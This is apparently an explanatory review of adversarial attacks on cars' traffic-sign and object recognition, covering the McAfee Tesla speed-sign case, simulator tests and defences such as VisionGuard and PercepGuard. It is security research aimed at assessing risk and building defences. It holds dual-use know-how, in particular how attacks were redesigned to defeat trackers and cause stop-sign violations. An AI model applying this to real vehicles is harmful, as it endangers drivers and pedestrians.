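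The 40 percent figure covers only signs that had already passed a selection. Morgulis and colleagues started with about 1,500 altered images, discarded most of them after tests on a second classifier, and picked the final set by hand. An attacker's first attempt would do far worse, and the team had expected fewer than 5 percent of unselected signs to work on the car.

The list of the car's reactions includes no wrong limit other than the one the team chose. If the list is complete, the car read every sign it misread as the chosen limit. Targeted attacks did much worse in the 2016 transfer tests on ImageNet classifiers. The attack on the car may have done better because speed limit signs look much alike and the classifiers the team used to build its alterations could recognize only eight of them, which left few other wrong answers.

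In the best-known case, a year later, researchers at the security company McAfee slightly altered a 35 mph sign, and the camera systems of two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, read it as 85. On a car with the right software, the cruise control began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before reaching it. McAfee had spent 18 months on the research. It informed Tesla and the camera's maker, Mobileye, in the autumn of 2019 and published in February 2020.

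McAfee calls the car's misreading of a 35 mph sign as 85 a targeted misclassification. In its earlier laboratory tests, it made its own classifier read a 35 mph sign as 45, and it does not mention choosing 85 beforehand. If nobody did, the attack was untargeted and the dangerous result was a matter of chance. The distinction matters much less once an attacker knows that the car reads a particular sign as 85, because the attacker can then use that sign to cause the error deliberately. A chosen label should also be easiest to force for pairs like 35 and 85, which differ in only one digit.

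Mobileye disputed how much the test proved. According to Beene (2020) in Bloomberg, the company said that such an alteration could fool human drivers too, and that it had designed the system to assist a driver, not to support a self-driving car. McAfee had found that many people who saw the sign did not notice the change. Both claims can be true, because a driver who notices nothing odd may have read the sign correctly or misread it. The sign is an adversarial example in the strict sense only if the driver reads it correctly.

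The acceleration also required a particular sequence of driver actions and, as far as McAfee could tell, the first version of the cruise control feature. A very limited test on a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera did not reproduce the misreading. Tesla had by then stopped using Mobileye cameras, and its newest cars did not appear to read signs at all. McAfee's head of threat research told Beene that such an attack was unlikely in practice until cars became fully autonomous. Tesla and Mobileye were interested in the findings but announced no plans to fix the older cars, many of which were on the road.

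The case shows that a misread speed limit could change the speed of a production car. It is weak evidence about cars on sale now, and it gives no success rate.

### Targeted attacks and memory

Wang and colleagues did not test attacks that make a car read one sign as another, so nobody has measured how spatial memorization affects targeted attacks. They note that a car approaching an altered sign may read it correctly at some moments and as the target class at others, and that the result then depends on which reading the car keeps.

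If the car keeps its first reading of a sign, the outcome depends on what it reads when it is farthest away. If a later reading replaces an earlier one, the outcome for a speed limit sign depends on the last reading before the car passes it, because the car displays the limit only then. The outcome for a stop sign is less clear, because the driver would see the right and the wrong sign in turn, or both at once. The researchers note that someone would first have to define what counts as a success.

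An invented example shows how the arithmetic of a targeted attack differs from that of hiding. Suppose a car tries to read a speed limit sign at five independent moments. Each time, it has a 20 percent chance of reading the true limit, a 30 percent chance of reading the attacker's chosen wrong limit and a 50 percent chance of detecting nothing. It detects nothing all five times on 0.5⁵, or 3.1 percent, of approaches. On the other 96.9 percent it stores a reading, which is the chosen limit 60 percent of the time. The car therefore ends up showing the chosen limit on about 58 percent of approaches and the true limit on about 39 percent.

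A count of frames would have given the targeted attack 30 percent and the hiding attack 50 percent. Missed frames lower a targeted attack's score in the laboratory, but in this example they hardly weaken the attack, because the car waits for the next reading. That could matter for signs like those of Chen and colleagues, which the detector reported on the road either as the chosen object or not at all. Their low targeted rates per frame are weak evidence of what a car with a memory would have stored.

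The 58 percent is the same whether the car keeps the first reading or the last, because the example uses the same probabilities at every distance. In practice, the probabilities change with distance. If an altered sign is misread only close up, a car that keeps its first reading would show the right limit, and a car that keeps its last would show the wrong one. The attack's success rate could then be close to zero on one car model and close to 100 percent on another, even if both use the same detector.

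Neither the parked-car trials nor the earlier road tests can establish which design the cars use. The parked-car trials showed each car only one sign at a time. In the road tests, the car that Morgulis and colleagues drove reported the chosen speed limit lap after lap, but they did not test whether it remembered signs, a design that Wang's team described only five years later.

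## Which kind of error is the most dangerous on the road?

Researchers disagree about which kind of attack is worst. Zimmer and colleagues write that hiding and untargeted attacks mostly disrupt service, while a targeted attack can cause a specific harm, such as a car speeding up at a stop sign. Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks on their four cars because hiding impairs a sign-reading system most directly, since the system does nothing if it detects no sign.

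Wang's team ranks attacks by how badly they damage the product, and Zimmer's team ranks them by how much harm they can do on the road. Neither team tested its ranking by measuring how a car drove. Wang's team also disagrees that a missed sign is only a disruption, since missing a stop sign can lead to a collision at an intersection.

### Four mistakes compared

A car keeps going whether it misses a stop sign or reads it as a 50 km/h limit, but in the second case it may also speed up to 50. The targeted error adds only this extra speed, so the two errors have the same result if the car was already doing 50. If it was doing 30, speeding up to 50 nearly triples the energy of a crash, because energy grows with the square of speed.

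The difference is larger for speed limits. A car that misses a 30 sign probably keeps its previous limit, so the error is at most the difference between the two limits. The error from a targeted attack doesn't depend on the previous limit. In McAfee's test, the cruise control began accelerating toward 85 mph after the car misread a 35 sign. Hiding that sign would have been as bad only if the car had just left a road with an 85 limit.

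Detecting a falsely low speed limit is dangerous on a fast road. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* gives the example of a 5 km/h limit on a highway, which could make a car brake suddenly and cause a rear-end collision. The paper does not test this claim. Hiding a speed limit sign would not normally cause such braking, so the risk comes from targeted and appearing attacks, and occasionally from an untargeted attack that happens to produce a low limit.

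Many other mix-ups hardly matter. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) rates every possible confusion between the signs in the German benchmark GTSRB as harmless (0 points), minor (1) or severe (10). Reading a pedestrian crossing sign as a school crossing sign is rated harmless. Reading a 30 limit as 80 is severe, and so is confusing 60 with 120 in either direction.

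They then ran an untargeted digital attack on three classifiers, using 6,315 images. The totals, harmless errors and averages below are calculated from their published accuracies and counts.

| Classifier | Wrong labels | Severe | Minor | Harmless | Average points per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 3,353 | 539 | 2,053 | 761 | 2.2 |
| VGG16 | 2,730 | 195 | 1,522 | 1,013 | 1.3 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 2,812 | 118 | 1,497 | 1,197 | 1.0 |

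Only 4 to 16 percent of the errors were severe. An attacker whose successes all produced severe labels would score 10 points for each, and so would match the harm of the untargeted attack with only about a tenth to a fifth as many successes. That supports Zimmer's position. In the ImageNet transfer benchmark described earlier, targeted methods succeeded between a fifth and nine tenths as often as untargeted ones, although the benchmark did not use road signs. The success rate needed to match the untargeted attack depends on the 10-to-1 weighting, which is a judgement, and some signs may have no severe wrong label to aim for.

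The ratings don't show how dangerous hiding attacks are compared with the other two kinds. Gao and colleagues list "failure to produce any output" as a hazard but give it no score. They also rate it harmless to misread a stop sign as a general danger sign, which is hard to accept because the car then has no instruction to stop. By that reasoning, missing the sign altogether should be nearly harmless too.

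### What stands between a wrong label and a crash

Most driving software has a tracker that ignores brief changes in the detector's output. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives typical settings. Baidu's Apollo software starts tracking an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. Another published setting drops it only after 40 misses.

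If an attack makes the detector miss an object in 90 percent of frames, independently of one another, the chance that it misses the object in six particular frames in a row is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. For 40 frames it is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5 percent. The tracker also delays false signs and wrong labels, because it needs more than one frame to start a track. In ordinary driving, *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes better results in towns to lower speeds, which give the tracker more frames to recover a missed sign.

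Maps help with some errors more than others. A map may still show a stop sign that the camera misses, if the map is complete. But Zimmer and colleagues expect a car to brake if it detects a 20 km/h sign where its map lists 80. If so, a cautious rule, such as obeying the lower limit, protects the car when it reads a limit as too high but not when it reads one as too low.

A car that runs a stop sign breaks a traffic rule but may still avoid a crash, because lidar can detect a vehicle crossing the intersection even if the camera has missed the sign. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 studies of attacks and defences in automated driving, therefore classes stop-sign hiding as a rule violation. It keeps "safety hazard" for errors such as failing to see the vehicle ahead, and uses "mobility degradation" for attacks that leave a car stuck, for example in front of a red light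 that never changes.

The last safeguard is the driver, if there is one. SAE, an engineering body, defines levels of automation from 0 to 5. At levels 1 and 2, which cover today's common driver assistance systems, the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car asks. At levels 4 and 5 the car needs no driver.

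In a car with driver assistance, an error usually causes harm only if the driver misses it too. The driver in McAfee's test braked in time, but was a researcher who expected the misreading, and an inattentive owner might not do as well. A driverless car has nobody on board to correct it, but it usually has more sensors and a detailed map. If it stops when in doubt, it can block the road.

### Tests of the whole driving system

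In a closed-loop test, the car's software reacts to what it sees, and its reaction changes what it sees next. Such tests are rare. According to Shen and colleagues, 25.4 percent of the studies they surveyed evaluated the whole system in some way. Among the studies on camera object detection, only 7.4 percent did.

A simulator study tested three hiding attacks at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph and in nine combinations of weather and light. The attacks by Eykholt's and Zhao's teams never made the car cross the stop line illegally. ShapeShifter succeeded at 10 mph but failed at every higher speed, although it fooled the detector in more than 90 percent of frames within 10 metres. The car had usually started tracking the sign before the attack began to work, and at 10 mph there were enough frames for the tracker to drop the sign.

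Wang, Luo and colleagues got a similar result with a different method. They filmed printed signs on a real road, measured how often each detector found them at each distance, and used those rates to simulate a car driving at 25, 30 and 35 mph. None of the five pairings of attack and detector caused a violation, though the attacks succeeded in up to 71.2 percent of frames on average.

Braking distance explains much of this. A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

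*d* = *v*² / (2*a*).

With hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph, 15 from 30 mph and 20 from 35 mph. If the car is already tracking the stop sign at that distance, it stops even if it loses sight of the sign later.

The 71.2 percent also overstates the effect of Eykholt's attack on YOLO v2. It is an average over nine distance ranges out to 45 metres, and YOLO v2 never detected even the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged the same way, its miss rate for the unaltered sign was 66.4 percent, so the attack added about 5 points.

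The researchers then redesigned the attacks to take the car's whole driving system into account.

| Attack and detector | Version | Missed, by frame | Violations at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt, YOLO v2 | Published | 71.2% | 0% | – | – |
| Eykholt, YOLO v2 | Redesigned | 87.8% | 100% | – | – |
| Jia, YOLO v3 | Published | 53.3% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Jia, YOLO v3 | Redesigned | 70.4% | 40% | 100% | – |
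| Jia, YOLO v5 | Published | 41.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jia, YOLO v5 | Redesigned | 62.3% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The dashes mark speeds that the team left out because the car did not always stop even for the clean sign. The 10 percent figure required a further change to the attack. Raising the attack's frame-by-frame success rate by roughly 20 points increased the violation rate from zero to about 70 percent on average, so low violation rates in closed-loop tests of older attacks do not show that hiding is harmless.

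Faster cars were easier to fool here, the opposite of what Shen's team found with ShapeShifter. Speed has two opposing effects. A slow car gives the tracker more frames in which to lose a sign, while a fast car has to detect the sign from farther away, where detectors are weaker. How hard the car brakes also matters. In a separate test at 35 mph, a published attack caused violations in 20 or 50 percent of runs, depending on the tracker settings, when the car braked gently. It caused none when the car braked hard.

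Hiding a person had worse results than hiding a sign. In simulation, a published attack that hides pedestrians caused the car to hit the pedestrian in about 47 percent of runs, and a redesigned version of the attack raised this to about 82 percent. The simulated car had no second sensor that might have detected the pedestrian. These collisions are hard to describe as a disruption of service. They suggest that the harm from hiding depends mostly on what the attack hides.

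In a simpler test in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), by contrast, a simulated car drove past an altered stop sign without stopping. It was travelling at 85 km/h and braked only when the detector's confidence passed a threshold. Traffic normally approaches stop signs much more slowly, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary intersections.

For appearing attacks, the best closed-loop evidence comes from DiffSign, the attack that fooled two production cars. In simulation it made the car stop for a nonexistent stop sign in all ten runs, while three earlier attacks never did. The simulated car recognised the earlier fakes only at short range, too late to react. A single false detection is therefore enough only if it comes early enough for the car to respond. The test counted stops and did not include the rear-end collisions that make needless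 stops dangerous.

The closest thing to a direct comparison of error types involves a different sensor, lidar. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested attacks on the lidar data that cars share with one another, which made a simulated car misjudge where other vehicles were. Making a vehicle appear in the car's lane caused false braking on 9 of 12 clear roads, and speed fell by 52 percent within a second. Making a stopped vehicle appear to be out of the way delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. In the worst case, the car was still doing 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact. False braking was more frequent and delayed braking looks more dangerous, but the two attacks were tested in different scenes.

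Some newer systems go straight from sensor data to steering and braking, without a separate step for reading signs. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked the cameras of two such systems in the simulator CARLA. All their attacks were untargeted, and some were intermittent. The driving score fell by as much as 99 percent.

That score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each violation: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but runs three stop signs scores 51, about the same as one that hits a single pedestrian. There is no penalty for speeding, so a car that misreads a limit as too high loses no points unless it hits something or breaks another rule. A car that freezes after 1 percent of the route scores 1, as low as one that crashes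 repeatedly, so a 99 percent drop in the score can come from either.

*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the kinds of failure separately, treating a car that freezes as a low-severity disruption and one that leaves the road or its route as a high-severity hijacking. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacked two driving models that reason in words, found that the effect on safety depended on the model and the type of incident. Some attacks masked one failure while causing another.

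No study appears to have run hiding, untargeted and targeted attacks on the same signs through the same driving system and compared the outcomes. On the available evidence, a targeted attack is probably the worst for speed limits, since the attacker can pick the most harmful number. For stop signs, hiding is about as bad as a targeted attack, unless the targeted attack also makes the car speed up. Mix-ups between similar warning signs are by far the least dangerous.

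### Has anyone used these attacks on public roads?

There appears to be no confirmed case of anyone maliciously using an adversarial sign on a public road. But such attacks could go unnoticed, because a driver whose car misses a sign or shows the wrong limit has little reason to suspect one.

People do interfere with cars and signs by simpler means. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that a man in Denver has repeatedly stopped Waymo's driverless taxis, boxed them in with traffic cones and thrown eggs at them. Police attribute around 30 eggings since September to him, according to Stumpf in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. The cars recognised the cones correctly and obeyed them, so this is what the survey calls mobility degradation, but without any error by the vision system.

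In the German town of Haldensleben, a prankster put up a convincing fake 70 km/h sign, and a speed camera caught about 400 drivers. Auto24's *Идеальный подлог* (2026) reports that the authorities cancelled the fines because the police could not establish when the sign had appeared. The fake fooled people, so it was not an adversarial example. A car's camera would probably also have read the sign correctly as 70.

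## Do defences protect equally against all three kinds of attack?

No defence described here protects equally against every aim and method of attack. Most defences examine one thing, such as the pixels of a sign, the label a model gives it, or how its bounding box moves between frames, but hiding, untargeted and targeted attacks disturb different things. For example, a defence that compares labels over time has no labels to compare if a hiding attack keeps the model from ever detecting the sign.

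### What a robustness figure covers

Researchers measure a defence by the attack success rate that remains, or by robust accuracy, the share of images for which the model's output is still correct under attack. Either figure applies only to the attacker's aim in the test and the changes the attacker was allowed to make.

A classifier *f* is robust to untargeted attack on an image *x* with true label *s* if

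*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *s* for every alteration *g* in the perturbation space.

If no alteration can change the label at all, none can change it to an 80 limit, so this property covers every target class at once. Robustness to a single target *t* requires only

*f*(*g*(*x*)) ≠ *t* for every alteration *g* in the perturbation space,

which leaves the attacker free to cause any other error.

Suppose a tester checks only whether an attacker can make the vision system read a stop sign as an 80 speed limit sign, and finds that the attack works on five of 100 photographs. The attacker could still be able to cause some other error in all of the other 95.

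An experiment tries only a few attacks, so the measured success rate is a minimum that a better attack may exceed. A certified defence relies instead on a mathematical proof, which also holds for attacks nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within the perturbation space, the set of changes the proof covers. A proof about small patches, for example, does not hold for a change that covers the whole sign.

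Figures for targeted and untargeted attacks don't cover hiding attacks unless the researchers tested for them. In a detect-then-classify pipeline, even a perfectly robust classifier can't identify a sign that the detector missed. For an object detector, an untargeted figure includes missed signs only if the study counted them as errors, as the ShapeShifter study did.

### Adversarial training and smoothing

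Adversarial training adds altered images with their true labels to the training data, so that the model learns to interpret them correctly. Most earlier work on physical attacks uses it as the main defence to test against, according to *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Smoothing cleans up the input without changing the model. The local version replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, so a single white pixel surrounded by red ones turns red. The non-local version uses pixels from a larger region.

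Both methods try to restore the correct label, so they should help against both targeted and untargeted errors. Zimmer and colleagues tested them on untargeted errors in simulated images of German signs, using the strongest form of their infrared attack. They also tested their own detector, described below, on photographs of real altered signs.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy on clean signs | Attack success |
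|---|---|---|---|
| None | Simulated | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Non-local smoothing | Simulated | 95.4% | 67.7% |
| Local smoothing | Simulated | 96.6% | 61.8% |
| Adversarial training | Simulated | 98.7% | 62.9% |
| Shape counting | Photographs, static | 100% | 2.05% |
| Shape counting | Photographs, moving car | 96.6% | 25.3% |

The three standard defences stopped about a third of the attacks, but more than six in ten still succeeded. Adversarial training barely reduced accuracy on clean signs, while smoothing made the model misread two to three more of them in every hundred.

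These tests don't show how often an attacker could still force a chosen label. They involved only classifiers, so they also don't show whether the defences work against hiding attacks.

### Looking for the alteration itself

Zimmer's own defence counts the shapes in a sign, because its alterations add many edges and shapes while ordinary signs contain few. A separate model, Segment Anything, divides the picture into shapes, and the software flags the sign as altered if there are more than a set number.

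On still photographs, the defence flagged none of 54 clean signs and missed about eight of 400 altered ones. On pictures taken from a moving car, it wrongly flagged about 16 of 476 clean pictures and missed about 293 of 1,158 altered ones. Zimmer and colleagues think it did worse from the car because some of those pictures were taken from up to 30 metres away, where the sign looks small and is hard to divide into shapes.

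The results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team set the cut-off using the same pictures it then used to score the defence. The defence also needed a cut-off of 22 shapes for the still photographs but nine for the moving car, whereas a car on the road would need one rule that works at every distance.

False alarms also matter, because a car may photograph a sign 50 times as it approaches. At a rate of one clean picture in 30, a defence would wrongly flag at least one picture on 82 percent of approaches if the pictures were independent. Successive pictures are alike, so the true figure would be lower, but the car would still need a rule for how many flagged pictures amount to an alarm.

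Shape counting does not use the label, so in principle it works equally well against targeted and untargeted errors. But it was tested on pictures from the team's experiments with classifiers, so there is no result for hiding attacks. In a pipeline, the shape counter would need a crop of the sign, which the detector can supply only if it finds the sign.

How much protection a defence offers also depends on what the car does after an alarm. If the car discards a flagged stop sign, it avoids the attacker's chosen label but still misses the sign. The defence has then turned a targeted attack into a hiding attack, although a study would count this as a success.

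Other defences look for printed patterns that seem out of place in a scene. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared many of them on 11 detectors, using hiding attacks on people in the main test and appearing attacks in an appendix. PAD, NAPGuard and NutNet did clearly better than the rest against hiding, but PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car. A defence's type did not predict how well it worked.

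These methods can help against hiding because they examine the whole image, not only the boxes that the detector reports. *DisPatch*, another method in this group, uses an image-generating model to replace suspicious patterns with harmless content so that the detector can find the person again. In one comparison, NutNet detected two conspicuous patterns but missed a third that looked more natural.

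Irshad and colleagues argue that defences are generally weak against attacks that look like ordinary wear. Many attacks use one recognisable kind of pattern, which a defence can learn to spot, but theirs imitate the cracks, rust and dirt of an old road sign. A car that rejected every sign with such damage would reject many genuine ones. Training the vision model on these imitations seems more promising, since it also made the model better at reading signs with real damage.

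### Proofs against patches

Certified defences usually assume that the attacker can change only a limited area of the image, called a patch. PatchCleanser, a defence for image classifiers, covers parts of the image in turn and checks whether the label changes. If covering one part changes the label, something in that part may have determined the original label.

Zimmer and colleagues give two reasons why defences that cover part of the image suit road signs badly. Covering the first digit of a speed limit sign makes a 30 and an 80 look the same, even if nobody has tampered with the sign. The covered area must also be larger than the patch, but their own alteration extends over the entire sign.

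DetectorGuard defends against hiding attacks by running a second model, built to resist patches, alongside the ordinary detector. The second model marks places that seem to contain an object, and the system raises an alarm if the detector has drawn no box there. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), DetectorGuard was the first defence with provable robustness to hiding by a patch, and it lowers performance on clean images by less than 1 percent. The proof covers only the objects in each dataset that meet its conditions.

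DetectorGuard does not cover wrong labels. A stop sign that the detector reports as a 50 limit still has a box, so DetectorGuard finds nothing missing. Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionGuard*, list seven certified defences, each of which addresses only one attack aim. Six are for classifiers, and only DetectorGuard is for detectors. They also consider the heavy computation impractical for real-time driving. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, who surveyed certified defences for autonomous vehicles, also emphasise that many problems remain unsolved.

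### Checks over time

A car sees an object in many frames, so a defence can check whether it behaves strangely. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes such a defence, called PercepGuard. It uses the position, height and width of an object's box in successive frames, but not the pixels inside it. A small neural network classifies the object from these measurements, and the system raises an alarm if the result differs from the detector's label. For example, if the detector labels an object a person, but it stays in the middle of the picture while the car travels at 40 miles per hour, it is probably the vehicle ahead.

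PercepGuard needed only five frames, about a sixth of a second of video, to decide whether there was an attack. On recorded drives, it caught nearly every simulated attack that made the detector mistake a car for a person, and it raised false alarms for about 5 percent of objects. When the attacker knew about the defence and designed the alteration to deceive both PercepGuard and the detector, the detection rate fell to between 86 and 99 percent, depending on the size of the alteration. In a simulator, where PercepGuard also received the speed of the car it protected and that car's speed relative to the object, it caught 99 percent of attacks even with the largest alterations.

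In road tests with images displayed or projected on the vehicle ahead, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. Both misses happened at 2 miles per hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

Hiding attacks defeat this approach. Man and colleagues state that neither PercepGuard nor any similar check based on a single type of sensor works on an object the detector has missed, because there are no bounding boxes to examine.

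It is also poorly suited to confusions between signs. The team sorted objects into a few broad kinds, with all traffic signs in one class, because they held that safety requires only coarse distinctions. That is reasonable for telling a car from a person, but a stop sign and an 80 limit sign both stand still at the roadside and move through the picture in the same way. *PhySense*, by Yu, Li and colleagues, also uses several kinds of evidence to detect misclassified objects, but Zimmer and colleagues doubt that it suits road signs, because signs have similar textures and do not interact with other objects.

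Han and colleagues designed VisionGuard to detect all three kinds of attack with a single check. It monitors the car's own motion instead of the objects around it. From the car's recent position, speed and heading, measured by satellite positioning and motion sensors, it predicts how the car will move next. If a detector finds a stop sign in some frames and misses it in others, the car repeatedly brakes and releases the brake, so its motion departs from the prediction. A single departure triggers only a warning, because ordinary braking can also make the car depart from the prediction. If the departures add up to more than a set amount within a short period, VisionGuard declares an attack and brings the car safely to a stop.

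The team compared it with DetectorGuard and PercepGuard in simulated drives towards altered stop signs. One alteration hid the sign from the detector, and the other made the detector read it as a speed limit of 50.

| Defence | What it examines | Hiding caught | Misreading caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | Objects without a box | 71.1% | 0% |
| PercepGuard | Movement of each box | 0% | 100% |
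| VisionGuard | Motion of the car | 100% | 100% |

The two zeros follow from the defences' designs. PercepGuard's 100 percent is more surprising, because signs move alike. Han's team counted a 10-second drive as caught if a defence flagged any moment of it, a loose standard under which false alarms can also count as catches. According to Han and colleagues, DetectorGuard scored below 100 percent on hiding attacks because the alteration was not the small, confined patch it was built to detect.

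VisionGuard was slow to react. Its alarm came after 6.5 seconds on average for hiding, more than halfway through the drive, and after 5.0 seconds for misreading. In a road test with a small unmanned vehicle, the alarm came at the fortieth frame. At 30 frames per second and 18 km/h, the vehicle had then covered 6.7 of the 10 metres to the sign. The remaining 3.3 metres were enough to stop from that speed, but a faster car would need an earlier warning. VisionGuard caught all the hiding signs in this road test and gave a false alarm for 3.3 percent of clean signs on one side of the road and none on the other. The test did not include signs that cause a wrong label.

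### An error that does not flicker

VisionGuard relies on attacks being intermittent. Han and colleagues watched the published videos of earlier attacks and found none that worked without interruption. They also derived an upper limit on the chance of fooling a detector in every frame. This limit shrinks exponentially with the number of frames, much like the chance of hiding a sign from a car with spatial memorization.

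This argument is weaker than it seems, because neighbouring frames are not independent and an attacker doesn't need to fool every frame. A car's tracking software smooths over isolated errors. On one drive past a sign that Zimmer's team had altered with infrared light, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label in all but one of 163 frames, and the team attributes the exception to motion blur. A check for changing labels would find almost nothing unusual. The car would probably also move smoothly, since steadily reading a speed limit of 50 would not make it brake and release.

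The same is true of a sign that the detector never picks up. The car drives as it would if there were no sign, so its motion gives no clue to the attack.

Zimmer's drive does not settle the question, because the team classified crops of the sign and did not test whether a detector would have found it in every frame. In other drives from the same tests, the attack was less consistent, succeeding in as few as 80 percent of frames, which would give a check more to detect. Zimmer and colleagues could not test VisionGuard on their signs because its code was either unavailable or impossible to adapt.

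A check for changes also needs a correct reading to start from. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes a language model that reviews seven frames of a drive. In the first three, the car recognises a stop sign and begins to slow down. From the fourth on, the label changes to a speed limit, and the language model detects the contradiction. But someone who alters a real sign does so before the car arrives. If the car misreads the sign from the start, there is no earlier label to contradict.

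Xu, Deng and Zhang, in *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*, propose a single check that robots can use for both hidden obstacles and misclassified objects. It compares a robot's physical state, such as its position, with the state that its perception system estimates.

### Maps, other sensors and filters

To notice a sign that is consistently missing, a car needs information that the attacker has not altered. A complete map can provide this for both hidden and misread signs, but Zimmer and colleagues point out that map data is often missing or out of date for new roads, indoor sites and construction zones. A sign that is not on the map is therefore weak evidence of an appearing attack, because it may be new.

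Man and colleagues suggest using lidar to check for objects the camera missed, assuming the attacker has not fooled both sensors. This helps with a hidden vehicle or pedestrian but not with a road sign. The assumption is not always safe, because one attack in VisionGuard's simulations hid an obstacle from a system that combined camera and lidar.

A second model can also examine the same camera image. For example, a model that outlines objects pixel by pixel still found the stop sign altered with the ShapeShifter method. To catch wrong labels, Man's team describes a method that checks a sign's shape, colour and text against its label. A stop sign must have eight sides, so the method can reject the label "80 limit" for an octagonal sign. Signs for 30 and 80 limits have the same shape and colour, so telling them apart depends on reading the first digit correctly.

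Unlike these checks, an infrared filter in front of the camera's sensor works equally well against hiding, untargeted and targeted attacks, provided that the attacker alters the sign with infrared light, as Zimmer's team did. The filter removes that light before it reaches the sensor. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) tests an infrared attack on 12 sign classifiers and recommends using such filters together with detection software.

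Zimmer and colleagues agree that an infrared-blocking filter would completely mask their alterations but reject it as impractical. Cameras need infrared light to see well at night and to pick out lane markings, and fitting filters to every camera on hundreds of thousands of cars a year would be expensive. They also tried putting infrared-absorbing film on the signs, but it made the signs harder to recognise in natural light.

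Infrared filters do not protect against stickers, posters or any other change in visible light. Kühr and colleagues built a prototype of their attack that works in visible light, which these filters would let through.
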